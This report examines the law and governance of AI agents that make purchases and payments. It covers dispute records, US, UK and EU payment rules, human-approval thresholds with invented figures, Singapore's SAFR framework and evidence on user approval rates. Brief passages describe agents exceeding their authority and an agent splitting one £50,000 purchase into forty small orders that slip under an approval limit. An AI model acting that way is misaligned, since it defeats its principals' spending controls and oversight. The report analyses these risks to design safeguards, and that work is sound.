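These records show that a cardholder enrolled an agent and what the agent ordered, but they may not show why it chose that item. TinyFish's unsigned newsletter *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* finds that the card networks' public dispute guides have no field for the mandate and no category for an agent's interpretation of its instructions. For example, a shopper might have asked for a refundable flight, but the confirmation shows only the non-refundable one the agent booked.

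Card systems also have difficulty classifying the payment. They distinguish payments the cardholder makes at the time from those a merchant collects later under an earlier authorisation. The later payments carry a code linking them to the transaction in which the cardholder proved their identity. FBT Gibbons points out that a payment an agent makes weeks later to a shop it chose itself fits neither category, because the cardholder is absent and there may be no earlier transaction with that shop to link to.

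Section 4.1.23 makes the cardholder responsible for anything the agent provider does, but Visa's contract with a bank cannot take away a consumer's statutory rights, so the section does not fully settle who bears the loss. Chargeflow also reports that the section adds no new dispute procedure. American Express, by contrast, has committed to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

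### Brokers in the United States

Securities brokers have stricter record-keeping duties than most firms that use agents. The SEC's Rule 17a-3 requires a broker to record, among other things, the terms of each customer order, the account, and the times of entry and execution. Rule 17a-4 generally requires the broker to keep these order records and its business communications for three years, and its main accounting records for six. If the broker stores them electronically, the system must either prevent changes or keep an audit trail that lets someone recreate the original.

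These duties still apply when an AI agent places the order. The law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), explains that FINRA regards its rules as technology-neutral and holds firms responsible for complying when they use generative AI. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* includes trade execution agents among the systems FINRA has observed. These agents analyse the market, generate strategies and place trades with varying levels of human oversight.

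Neither the SEC nor FINRA has said whether a prompt to an AI model, or the model's output, is itself a record that a broker must keep, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026). If an employee types "sell half the client's shares before noon" and an agent does so, the prompt looks like an internal instruction about the firm's business, and Rule 17a-4 covers internal communications. A broker could still argue that a prompt is like a search query, which it need not archive, but a cautious broker would keep at least the prompts that can lead to trades.

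Supervision is another reason to keep these records. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker to have written procedures and a system reasonably designed to ensure that its staff and business comply with the law. Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI* lists concerns that FINRA has raised, including agents that exceed their authority and multi-step decisions that are difficult to reconstruct. If an agent traded outside a client's instructions, a broker without the prompts would struggle to show that it had supervised the agent properly. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that supervision and record duties change materially once software can act. That is a law firm's interpretation of existing rules, which FINRA has not rewritten for agents.

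A broker can be fined for a missing record even when no customer has lost money. The SEC has fined many firms because employees discussed business on private messaging apps that the firms didn't archive.

### A US shopper's agent overspends

Suppose a shopper in the United States tells an agent to buy headphones for no more than $200, and it spends $320. Whether the shopper can recover the money depends partly on whether the agent paid by debit or credit card.

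Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. A consumer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two business days of learning that the card was lost or stolen loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for later reports, and a consumer who doesn't report within 60 days of the bank statement can lose the full amount of transfers made after that period.

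However, if the shopper gave someone the card or another means of access, the regulation treats that person's payments as authorised until the shopper tells the bank they no longer are. The official commentary applies this even when a relative or colleague spends more than the shopper allowed. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* extends the reasoning to AI agents and calls the law on disputes between users and their banks largely settled. Chargeflow considers the question open and notes that *Agentic AI Payments*, a white paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US banks, also raises it.

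The uncertainty comes partly from the word "person", which Regulation E defines as a human or an organisation, and software is neither. If the agent is the shopper's tool, the shopper started the transfer and it is authorised. If the agent's provider counts as the person, the shopper gave it access, and the exclusion probably applies. Either way, the shopper pays the $320.

The shopper has a better argument if the provider received only a payment token limited to $200, and a fault let the larger payment through. The shopper could then say they never gave the provider the means to spend $320. A record of the limit would be essential. If the purchase came after the shopper cancelled the agent's access, proof of when they cancelled would be essential too. In court, the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, so it may lose if it can't show that the shopper enrolled the agent.

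Under Regulation Z, whether an agent's use of a credit card was authorised depends on whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the shopper's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that the agent may act. A seller that receives a valid token through an approved platform has such a reason, even if the shopper set a $200 limit in a private chat that the seller couldn't see. The card issuer has to prove authority, and if the use was unauthorised, the shopper is liable for at most $50.

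Regulation Z also lets the shopper dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or did not receive as agreed. Goodwin explains that the issuer must credit the shopper's account if a reasonable investigation supports the claim, and that in practice the seller bears the loss. The order confirmation and delivery record would support the shopper if the seller sent the wrong headphones, but would support the seller if it sent what the agent ordered. Even then, the shopper may try to present an unwanted purchase as a failed delivery.

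Both routes may be unavailable if the agent paid with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency. FBT Gibbons cites x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website without a human involved. Payments through it settle immediately, and the shopper has no right to a chargeback. Even a complete record of the $200 limit could then help the shopper only in a claim against the seller or the agent's provider.

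### A business payment under Article 4A

Regulation E doesn't protect the manufacturer, because it covers only consumers' accounts. If the manufacturer paid for the sensors by wire transfer from a US bank, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code would decide whether the manufacturer or the bank bears the loss. Every US state has adopted Article 4A in some form.

Suppose the finance agent's mandate allows payments of up to £40,000, but the agent sends the full £50,000. If the agent had authority under ordinary agency law, the manufacturer is bound. If it didn't, the manufacturer usually still bears the loss, provided it had agreed a commercially reasonable security procedure with the bank, and the bank followed it and acted in good faith. A typical procedure might check a digital certificate and a code. The agent would pass because the manufacturer had given it both.

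Article 4A lets a customer shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order did not come from anyone the customer had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got access through a source the customer controlled. That could help after an attack on the bank's own systems, but is unlikely to when the manufacturer's own agent misread its mandate.

A written instruction to the bank could change the outcome. If the manufacturer had told the bank to reject any payment above £40,000 from the agent's account, and the bank had agreed and had time to act, the bank would have to show that it complied. The same limit in the manufacturer's internal mandate doesn't give the manufacturer this protection, because the bank never saw the mandate. Logs showing that the bank skipped a required check could also shift the loss to the bank.

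Article 4A has a separate rule for errors, including duplicate payments. If the manufacturer and the bank agreed on a procedure to detect duplicates, the manufacturer can avoid paying twice by proving that it followed the procedure and that the bank would have caught the error if it had followed it too. The manufacturer therefore needs its own log of what it sent, including the unique order number on each payment. It must also check its statements, since it generally loses the right to object one year after the bank notifies it of the payment.

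### The UK and the EU

Under UK and EU law, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider. Someone else may start the payment on the payer's behalf. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, but a payer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence may have to bear the loss.

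These rules put more of the burden of proof on the provider than the US rules appear to. A provider must show that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical failure. Its record that someone used the payment card or app doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorised the transaction. So a bank with a perfect log of a token being used could lose if it had no record of the customer's consent.

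Where the spending limit is set also matters. If a British shopper had set the agent's limit at £200 with the bank, a £320 payment would appear to fall outside the agreed consent. If the limit existed only in the shopper's conversation with the agent, and the bank had agreed to accept the agent's token for any amount, the bank could argue that the payment was authorised. The shopper would then have to pursue the agent's provider.

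UK and EU law can also give consumers a refund from their bank for an authorised payment made through the seller, if they hadn't approved an exact amount and the final amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask. The rule plausibly covers some agent purchases, but a clear £200 limit might help the consumer less than expected if the bank argued that the consumer had seen and accepted the final price.

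Customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, but must do so without undue delay once they know about it. An agent provider that kept order confirmations only for Visa's minimum of 120 days could delete them about nine months before that deadline. The bank would still have the payment record, but it might have no record of what the agent had bought.

The manufacturer may not get these protections. A UK or EU bank can agree with a business customer that the burden-of-proof rule and several of the rules on liability do not apply, unless the business has fewer than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet. The manufacturer's bank contract, which it may have signed long before it bought an agent, could therefore determine who loses the £50,000.

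Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that regulators might borrow from the UK's rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. In most cases, the sending provider must reimburse the consumer, up to £85,000, and the receiving provider pays half the reimbursement. The analogy is weaker when an agent mistakenly buys the wrong headphones than when a fraudster manipulates it, because the headphone seller may have done nothing wrong.

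The UK Treasury has consulted on whether its rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agent payments. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, and Chargeflow found no published response by 16 November.

### Claims against the agent's provider or the seller

When the bank doesn't have to refund the money, the customer may blame the agent's provider. Goodwin considers this the least settled part of the law and expects the result to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the user one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, and the provider could reply that the user never mentioned connection times.

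A record that the customer ticked a box would not settle that question. Goodwin recommends keeping a record of what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. For the overpriced headphones, a saved screen showing "maximum $200" would probably help the shopper, while one showing "about $200, agent may use its judgement" would help the provider. If the provider saved no screen, a court would have to choose between the shopper's memory and the provider's account. The provider's terms of service might also limit its liability, whatever the records show.

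A seller may deliver exactly what the agent ordered and still face a chargeback, without access to the customer's conversation with the agent. Large merchants can shift this risk to the agent platform by contract, but Goodwin says smaller ones have less leverage. They often have little technical evidence either. According to figures from the security company Arkose Labs, cited by Chargeflow, only 2.3 percent of legitimate agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 carried a verified signature under one common method.

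In the dispute over the wrong sensors, the bank paid the amount and account that the manufacturer's finance agent specified, so the manufacturer's claim is against the supplier. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no human knows about or reviews their actions, so the manufacturer can't escape the order simply because nobody read it. But if the firms had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and the supplier ignored it, the manufacturer may be able to cancel a duplicate order that the procedure would have caught. The manufacturer would need evidence that the firms agreed on the procedure and that it followed the procedure itself.

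A party that loses a record doesn't automatically lose its case. US federal courts can presume that a missing electronic record was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party should have preserved it for litigation and destroyed it to keep it from the other side. A supplier that routinely deletes negotiation messages after 90 days, before anyone expects a dispute, would probably avoid that presumption. A manufacturer suing the supplier would still have to prove its case without the messages.

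### Must both sides keep matching records?

None of these laws generally requires both sides of an agent-to-agent deal to keep matching records of how they reached it. The AI Act's logging duties apply to one system at a time. Payment rules bind financial firms. Visa's rules bind the agent platform and its banks but do not require the seller to store the same mandate.

Some existing duties produce partly matching records. For US securities, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) links the reports of the brokers at both ends of a routed order. It covers an AI agent's orders if they pass through those brokers.

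Tax law comes closer to requiring a full record of the sensor order. In the UK, a VAT-registered supplier must generally issue a VAT invoice to a business customer and keep a copy, and the manufacturer needs the invoice to reclaim the tax. Both firms should therefore keep a document for six years that shows the same quantity, price and description. But the invoice doesn't have to identify the agents, mention an approval or describe the offers they refused. It records the supplier's account of the sale, so if it listed the wrong part, it wouldn't show whether the manufacturer's agent had ordered that part.

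Consumers get a similar, limited record. UK and EU sellers must confirm a distance contract on paper, by email or in another lasting form, but the consumer has no duty to keep the confirmation. The seller has no general duty to keep a record of the shopping agent's search. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let consumers choose when an agent must ask for confirmation. As Chargeflow describes it, the proposal would strengthen evidence of consent but would not create a matching log on the seller's side.

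According to Chargeflow, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that it was too early for new laws on AI agents and that audit trails show what really happened. For now, the manufacturer and the supplier would have to agree by contract to keep the same offers, signed terms and transaction number for the same period. If their agents met for the first time on the web and neither asked for such a clause, the invoice might be the only record of the deal that both firms had to keep.

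## Where should a human have to approve?

Existing law rarely specifies when a person must approve an AI agent's purchase before it takes effect, so a firm that lets an agent buy for it has to decide. The purchasing agent would save the production manager little time if the manager had to approve every order, but without any approvals the manufacturer might not discover a bad £50,000 order until the wrong sensors arrived.

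Most proposals let agents complete routine purchases and send the rest to a person. The Euro Banking Association (2026), a payments industry body separate from the EU's banking regulator, lists procurement among five promising uses for agents. Its conditions for safe use include "human in command" checkpoints for critical decisions. But someone has to define "critical" in terms software can check before the software can apply that rule.

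### Seven triggers

The *amount* is the easiest condition to check. A wrong order for £50,000 can cost far more than one for £500, yet may take a person about as long to review. But the amount is a poor guide on its own, because a large order from a supplier the buyer has used for ten years may be safer than a £2,000 order from a website that appeared last week.

*Cumulative exposure* is the total the agent has committed over a period. It matters because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. An agent that has misunderstood which sensor is "the usual" one will probably order the wrong one again.

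*Irreversibility* determines how much of a loss the manufacturer can recover. It can probably return standard sensors for a fee, but not sensors that the supplier has calibrated for its order. Because a deal is harder to cancel once both agents have committed, the approval should come before the purchasing agent accepts the offer.

A *new counterparty* has no delivery record and may be a fraud. It also has less future business to lose than a regular supplier if it refuses a refund. However, a fraudster could deliver a few £100 orders to become a known supplier. The software should therefore compare each order with the supplier's past deliveries, so that a supplier who has delivered £500 of parts still counts as new for a £50,000 order.

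Changed bank details justify a human check even on small payments. IETF's *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an individual draft with no official standing, describes frauds that use hacked or imitated business email. The payer is genuine and the signature is valid, but the money goes to a new account. Checking the signature doesn't catch this, and neither does comparing the payment with the invoice if the fraudster wrote the invoice. The reviewer has to call the supplier on a number the payer already had.

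*Unusual terms* can make a deal cost more than its price. The sensor contract might renew automatically for three years, or exclude all liability for faulty parts. Software can easily compare the price and payment date with earlier orders, but it judges free-text clauses less reliably. The manufacturer could give its agent a standard contract and require approval for any change to the wording.

A *conflict of interest* arises when the agent's provider gains from a particular choice, for example through a commission from one supplier. The order may still be good, but the agent's mistakes are more likely to favour that supplier. The manufacturer usually can't detect the conflict from the order, so this trigger for human approval depends on the provider disclosing the commission.

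*Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis of agent payments in Europe by the law firm Osborne Clarke, recommends limits on the amount and frequency of payments, lists of allowed and blocked payees, and "step-up" conditions under which the user must authenticate again.

The agent should not decide whether a trigger applies, because an agent that has misread an order may also wrongly conclude that the order is routine. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that the firm write its human checkpoints into a specification that separate software enforces. The application pauses at a checkpoint until a person responds, so the pause doesn't depend on the agent choosing to stop. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of selected parts of the design.

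### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help the manufacturer set the threshold. Let *p* be the chance that an order is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error if there is one, and *L* the loss that the manufacturer couldn't recover afterwards. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the manufacturer also pays for the reviewer's time and the delay. The order should therefore go to a person when:

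p × d × L > cost of review + cost of delay

Suppose that 1 percent of the agent's orders are wrong, a reviewer catches 60 percent of those errors, and each catch lets the manufacturer recover half the order's value. Review and delay together cost £50. All the figures in this calculation are invented. Reviewing the £50,000 order would save an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × £25,000 = £150, three times its cost. Review breaks even on an order of about £16,700 (£50 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5)), so the software should escalate the £50,000 order.

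If the reviewer catches only 10 percent of errors, the average saving on the £50,000 order falls to £25 and the break-even rises to £100,000. Under the rule, the order should then go through without review. The manufacturer might do better to improve the review, since raising *d* from 10 to 60 percent would save another £125 on average on this order alone. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on how accurate reviewers are.

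The other triggers work by changing *p* or *L*. The table keeps the cost of review and delay at £50 throughout.

| Invented case | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Share of value lost | Break-even order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known supplier, standard part | 1% | 60% | 50% | about £16,700 |
| Same order, poor review | 1% | 10% | 50% | £100,000 |
| Custom part, no returns | 1% | 60% | 100% | about £8,300 |
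| New supplier | 3% | 60% | 80% | about £3,500 |
| Changed bank details, checked by phone | 20% | 90% | 100% | about £280 |

A firm with one limit for every order would therefore review too many routine purchases and too few risky ones.

The manufacturer can only estimate *p* roughly, from experience. If it checks 1,000 past orders and finds 10 errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even would lie between about £9,300 and £33,300. The £20,000 limit from the earlier example falls within that range, and the £50,000 order would need a person's approval at either end. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so the manufacturer should lower its thresholds after an update until it has checked some new orders.

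The estimate of what a delay would cost needs a reliable source too. If the supplier's agent claims that the £5 price expires in ten minutes, waiting for the manager appears very expensive, and the rule may call for skipping the review. Fraudsters also invent deadlines to avoid review. The manufacturer should estimate the cost of delay from its own production plan, not from the seller's messages.

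### Forty orders of £1,250

Suppose the supplier's website accepts no more than 250 sensors per order, so the purchasing agent splits the purchase into 40 orders of £1,250. Reviewing one of these orders would save an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × £625 = £3.75, far less than the £50 the review costs. Each order is below the approval limit, so the agent spends £50,000 without anyone's approval. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rule.

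A lower limit on each order is a poor solution because reviewing all 40 would cost £2,000. If the agent has chosen the wrong part, it has probably done so in every order, so reviewing one could reveal the mistake.

A running total treats the orders as one purchase. With a limit of £16,700, the first 13 orders go through, for £16,250 in all. The fourteenth would take the total to £17,500, so the software sends it to the manager. If the manager notices the wrong part number, the remaining 27 orders, worth £33,750, never go out. The manufacturer still has to try to return the sensors from the first 13.

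The software should also show the manager the whole series, because one £1,250 order for 250 sensors would look harmless on its own. The approval must state whether it covers only the fourteenth order or all the remaining ones.

Somebody must decide which orders to add together. If the agent buys £12,500 of sensors from each of four suppliers, no supplier's total reaches £16,700. Each agent's total can also stay below that amount if the manufacturer runs 20 copies of the agent. The manufacturer therefore needs totals by supplier, by agent and for the whole firm.

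If spending totals reset on the first of each month, an agent can spend £16,000 on the last day and another £16,000 the next morning. A total for the past 30 days avoids this. It should count an order when the agent commits to it, since the payment may come weeks later.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts only the manufacturer's losses. If the wrong sensors go into a machine's emergency stop, a worker could be injured, and the calculation would include any compensation the manufacturer had to pay but not the harm to the worker. The manufacturer should therefore require approval for every safety part, whatever its price. It should also require approval for dangerous chemicals and for purchases that would reveal somebody's medical history.

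An average also doesn't distinguish a loss the firm can absorb from one that would ruin it. Suppose an order has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £500,000. With *d* at 60 percent, a review saves an average of £30, so under the rule it isn't worth spending £50 on one. But a small manufacturer that would go bankrupt from the loss should still pay for the review. A firm therefore needs an absolute limit based on what it can afford to lose.

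Reviewers also mistakenly refuse some sound orders. If they refuse 2 percent of them, and each refusal costs £1,000 in lost production, the average cost of a review rises by about £20. The break-even order value then rises from £16,700 to about £23,300.

Some benefits of review are also missing. A manager who reads a few orders each week may notice that the agent has started to favour one supplier, even if no single order is wrong. The manufacturer could get part of this benefit by checking a random sample of small orders after they go through.

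### Singapore's SAFR framework

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Its design sorts actions in more detail than a single limit would. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed SAFR with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

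SAFR places a check between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The system first confirms that the agent is on the firm's register. The disposition engine then compares the action with the firm's rulebook, which can include company policies, legal requirements, product rules and limits set by the user, and assigns one of four outcomes.

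| SAFR's term | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | Paying a known supplier's £900 invoice, which matches an order |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, but the system flags it for review | Paying £900 to a supplier for the first time |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | Paying £50,000 for sensors when the limit is £20,000 |
| Deny | The action does not take place | Paying an account on a blocked list |

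A tamper-evident log records each decision, including the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome, according to Fintech News Singapore.

A simple approval threshold has no equivalent of "observe", which flags an action without delaying it. Observing is useful where the firm can reverse the action. If the £900 goes to a fraudster and can't be recovered, the flag can at most help prevent the next payment.

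SAFR lets each firm set its own rules, so two banks could both follow it while one paused payments at £1,000 and the other at £100,000. Its checks also rely on the facts in the envelope being correct. If the agent enters the wrong part number, the engine can confirm that the price is within the limit and still let the wrong order through.

Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a legal commentary, argues that SAFR moves control from human sign-off to rules that software checks, because agents act faster than people can intervene. That is a fair description of routine actions, but a person still decides the ones that are escalated. If a firm handles a million payments a day and its rules escalate a tenth of them, its staff face 100,000 decisions a day.

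The framework is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum still expects MAS inspectors to ask about it, because earlier voluntary MAS frameworks came to shape supervision. PYMNTS reports that MAS told Singapore's parliament on 5 August that its general AI risk guidelines, which it was still finalising, would cover AI agents.

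### Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would let consumers choose the approval threshold. Article 26 applies to businesses that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts without human intervention. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that such software includes both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. According to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the article covers even software that asks for approval every time.

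When consumers first use such an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes
- confirm only contracts that meet criteria the consumer has set, such as a maximum price
- confirm none, so that the agent concludes contracts alone

CIOtrends reports that the business would have to confirm this choice in a lasting form, such as an email. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) adds that the criteria could include time limits and that consumers could change their choice at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must show the main details, including the price and the seller's identity. Consumers who choose full autonomy keep their ordinary consumer rights.

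Whatever level of autonomy the consumer has chosen, if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. Suppose a shopper has chosen full autonomy, and the agent finds a €30 phone cable from a shop that pays the agent's provider to suggest products. The agent must disclose the payment and ask before buying, though it could buy the same cable without asking if its provider earned only subscription fees.

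The escalation rule would not justify asking the shopper to confirm the purchase of one cable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the conflict of interest gave a 10 percent chance of a bad choice, the shopper caught half of those, and each bad choice cost €15. Confirmation would then save 75 cents on average. The case for Article 26 is stronger across millions of purchases, where small biases add up and individual shoppers can't see them. The law professor Christoph Busch, whose research the Commission's impact assessment cites, says the disclosure duty should stop AI agents from becoming "double agents", CIOtrends reports. But an agent that depends on commissions might ask for confirmation so often that people confirm without reading.

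The wording leaves room for dispute about when the exception applies. According to CIOtrends, the law firm Bristows finds it unclear whether a commission paid only after a completed sale is a payment "for proposing" the contract. If it isn't, many providers could avoid that part of the exception by changing when they get paid, though the rule on conflicts might still apply to them. William Fry notes that a shop's own assistant has an obvious interest in selling the shop's products. On a broad reading, the assistant could never buy from that shop without asking.

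Article 27 reduces the information duties when software acts on both sides of a deal. This makes sense for details that no person would read, but the record of what the seller's agent disclosed may matter if the consumer disputes the purchase. The proposal leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so Article 26 wouldn't settle who pays when a consumer has chosen full autonomy and the agent misreads an instruction.

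The proposal wouldn't apply to the sensor order because it covers only dealings between businesses and consumers (Legal 500, *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 26 also excludes financial services, so the proposal wouldn't cover an agent choosing a loan or an investment for a consumer, even though a mistake there could cost far more than a bad cable.

None of this is law yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final act came into force, and fines could reach up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. Legal 500's *Inside The EU’s Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), written before the proposal appeared, estimated that the act would not be in force before the end of 2028.

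### Strong customer authentication

EU and UK payment law already requires people to take part in many electronic payments, under a rule called strong customer authentication. According to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, the bank or other payment provider must check at least two independent factors, which can be something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The payer must also be told the amount and who will receive it.

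Its main purpose is to prevent fraud, but it also works as an approval step. A shopper who sees "£320 to Headphone Shop" before touching the fingerprint sensor can stop the payment. An AI agent can't provide a fingerprint, and if it could enter the password and read the code sent to the phone, the check would no longer show that a person had agreed. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, considers the requirement badly suited to agents that make several payments for a consumer.

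Solicitors Journal suggests ways to fit agents into the existing rules. The shopper could authenticate once, when setting up the agent, and the agent could then pay with a token based on that authentication. The shopper could also put certain shops on a list of trusted payees, which can exempt later payments from authentication. Both methods prove that the shopper authorised something at the start, but the shopper may not have known the later amounts or, with a general token, perhaps even the payees. Whether this initial authorisation is enough depends on how the provider designs the consent.

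The EU's technical standards already use running totals. A provider may skip strong authentication for an online payment of up to €30, but only until such payments since the last check exceed a limit of either €100 in total or five payments, depending on which measure the provider uses. An agent buying forty €25 items would therefore soon need the shopper to authenticate again, unless another exemption applied.

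The standards also exempt payment systems that only businesses can use, if the authorities are satisfied that the systems are secure enough. The manufacturer's £50,000 payment might go through one of these, in which case no person would have to authenticate it and the manufacturer's own approval rule would be the main safeguard.

The EU has no special payment rules for AI agents. Osborne Clarke wrote in March 2026 that the ordinary payment rules and authentication standards applied to them, but that lawmakers or supervisors might later issue specific guidance. The EU has reached a provisional agreement on new payment legislation. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026) explains that the EU will write its rules on firms' conduct directly into a regulation, while the UK plans to move most of its conduct rules into the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook.

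The UK government is going further and has committed to revoking the statutory requirements for authentication so that the FCA can write rules based on outcomes. A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) describes this decision as confirmed. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledges that the current rules predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents. It also cites a review which found that strong authentication had reduced fraud but made paying more burdensome. Rules based on outcomes could allow a bank to accept an agent's signed mandate if the bank showed that this prevented fraud as well as a fingerprint does.

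The FCA has not yet said whether an agent's request counts as the customer's consent, so for now British banks have to decide for themselves. In March, Payment Expert (2026) reported that the regulator would consider whether agent payments needed new rules. In later guidance, described in The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA told firms to work out how they will recognise an agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. It also asked them to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liability they would take on by doing so. On 19 October the FCA promised to develop a framework with industry covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

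### Who should set the threshold?

SAFR mostly lets the financial firm decide when a human must approve, Article 26 lets the consumer decide, with one legal exception, and strong customer authentication leaves the decision to lawmakers. The disagreement is partly about who has the best information and partly about who bears the loss.

Principals have a strong claim to set the approval threshold because they know what they want and usually pay for a mistake. The manufacturer knows how urgently it needs sensors and how large a loss it could absorb. But a consumer who chooses "never ask" on first opening an app hasn't yet seen how often the agent makes mistakes. People within a firm can also have different interests. The production manager suffers if the sensors arrive late, while the finance department has to explain the missing £50,000, so the manager may prefer a higher threshold than is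 good for the firm.

The firm that supplies the agent or handles the payment sees many more transactions, so it can estimate how often the agent makes mistakes and notice when a bank account has received money from several fraud victims. But it will weigh its own costs first. A provider that earns a commission on each sale loses money when a confirmation screen makes people hesitate. A bank that must refund unauthorised payments has the opposite incentive and may interrupt too many legitimate ones. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, says organisations should define who is responsible for what, both internally and with outside vendors. A contract that lets the provider set the approval threshold but leaves all the losses with the manufacturer would give the provider less reason to prevent them.

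A marketplace can apply one rule to every buyer and seller, and may notice when an agent splits an order among several of its sellers. But it can't see purchases made elsewhere, and if it earns a commission, it has the same conflict of interest as the provider. It may use an approval rule to keep out rival agents by making their users confirm every purchase while its own assistant buys without asking.

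A European marketplace might make human confirmation a condition of entry for agents, since the Digital Fairness Act proposal wouldn't give them a general right to use marketplaces. In the US, Amazon and the AI company Perplexity disputed whether Perplexity's shopping agent could use Amazon's site. William Fry reports that an appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against the agent. On the evidence before it, the court treated the user directing the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems under a federal computer crime law. The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to use marketplaces either.

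Legislation can protect people whom the other three might ignore, such as a worker injured by a faulty sensor, and it can stop a provider with a conflict of interest from switching off confirmation. It is much less suited to setting an approval threshold, because a £20,000 limit would be too high for most households and too low for a large manufacturer. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in a June speech quoted by PYMNTS that legislation "will never keep up" with AI, though he accepted that some areas would still need detailed rules. The AI Act's oversight article sets no threshold and, in most cases, requires only that people be able to intervene.

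The party that bears most of the loss should probably set the ordinary threshold, and others should be able to add requirements but not remove any. For the sensor order, the manufacturer would set its limit at £20,000, the bank could require a check on any new account, and the law could require approval for safety parts. The agent would have to stop if any of these rules required it to.

If several layers require approval, each could also stop the same order. The manager might approve the £50,000 purchase, and then the marketplace and the bank might each ask for approval again. A single signed approval of the final terms, like a closed mandate in AP2, could satisfy all three layers if the marketplace and the bank agreed to accept it. The bank would still have to check a new account separately, because the manager's signature would not prove that the account belonged to the supplier.

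## Do human approvals catch the errors they are meant to catch?

The threshold calculation for the sensor order assumed that a good review catches 60 percent of wrong orders and a poor one 10 percent. Recent experiments with AI agents produced results close to both figures.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Most of the data come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. The company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97 percent.

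To judge how well a manager catches errors, we need to know how many of the wrong orders the manager refused. Ordinary approval data doesn't include this number, because nobody has marked which orders were wrong. Suppose the purchasing agent submits 1,000 orders, 10 of them wrong, and the manager approves 970. The 30 refusals could include all 10 wrong orders or none of them. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would have approved 990.

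Other evidence suggests that some users approve requests without reading them. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the whole plans they are asked to approve, but 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with, but the gap also suggests that they read plans more closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry.

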